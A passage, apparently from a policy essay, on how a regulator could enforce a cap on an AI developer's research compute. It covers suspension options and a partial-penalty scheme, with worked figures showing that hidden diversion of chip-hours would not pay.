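Suspending the hypothetical developer's whole fleet would waste $48 million of chip time a day and cut off its customers. Suspending only the research allowed by a 15 percent cap would waste about $7 million a day. But if the auditor suspects that the developer is disguising research as customer serving, stopping the declared research won't stop any hidden research. The regulator would have to suspend the suspicious accounts or switch off the clusters they use. To reduce the risk that the power to suspend is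 abused, the regulator could require a body other than the auditor to approve each suspension beforehand.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings with partial penalties, which fall between investigation and suspension, so that a developer can't accumulate a large violation through many doubtful ones. For example, the regulator could multiply any unexplained chip-hours above the alarm level by eight and deduct the result from the developer's next research allowance. An honest developer would lose an average of 1.1 million chip-hours a fortnight, about 2 percent of what a 15 percent cap allows. A developer that diverted 2 percent of its fleet would lose 8.4 million. The diversion would gain it 6.7 million chip-hours but increase its deduction by 7.3 million, so the developer would be worse off even if the regulator never proved the diversion. Honest developers would lose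 some of their allowance because of measurement errors, but they could reduce these losses by keeping more accurate records.
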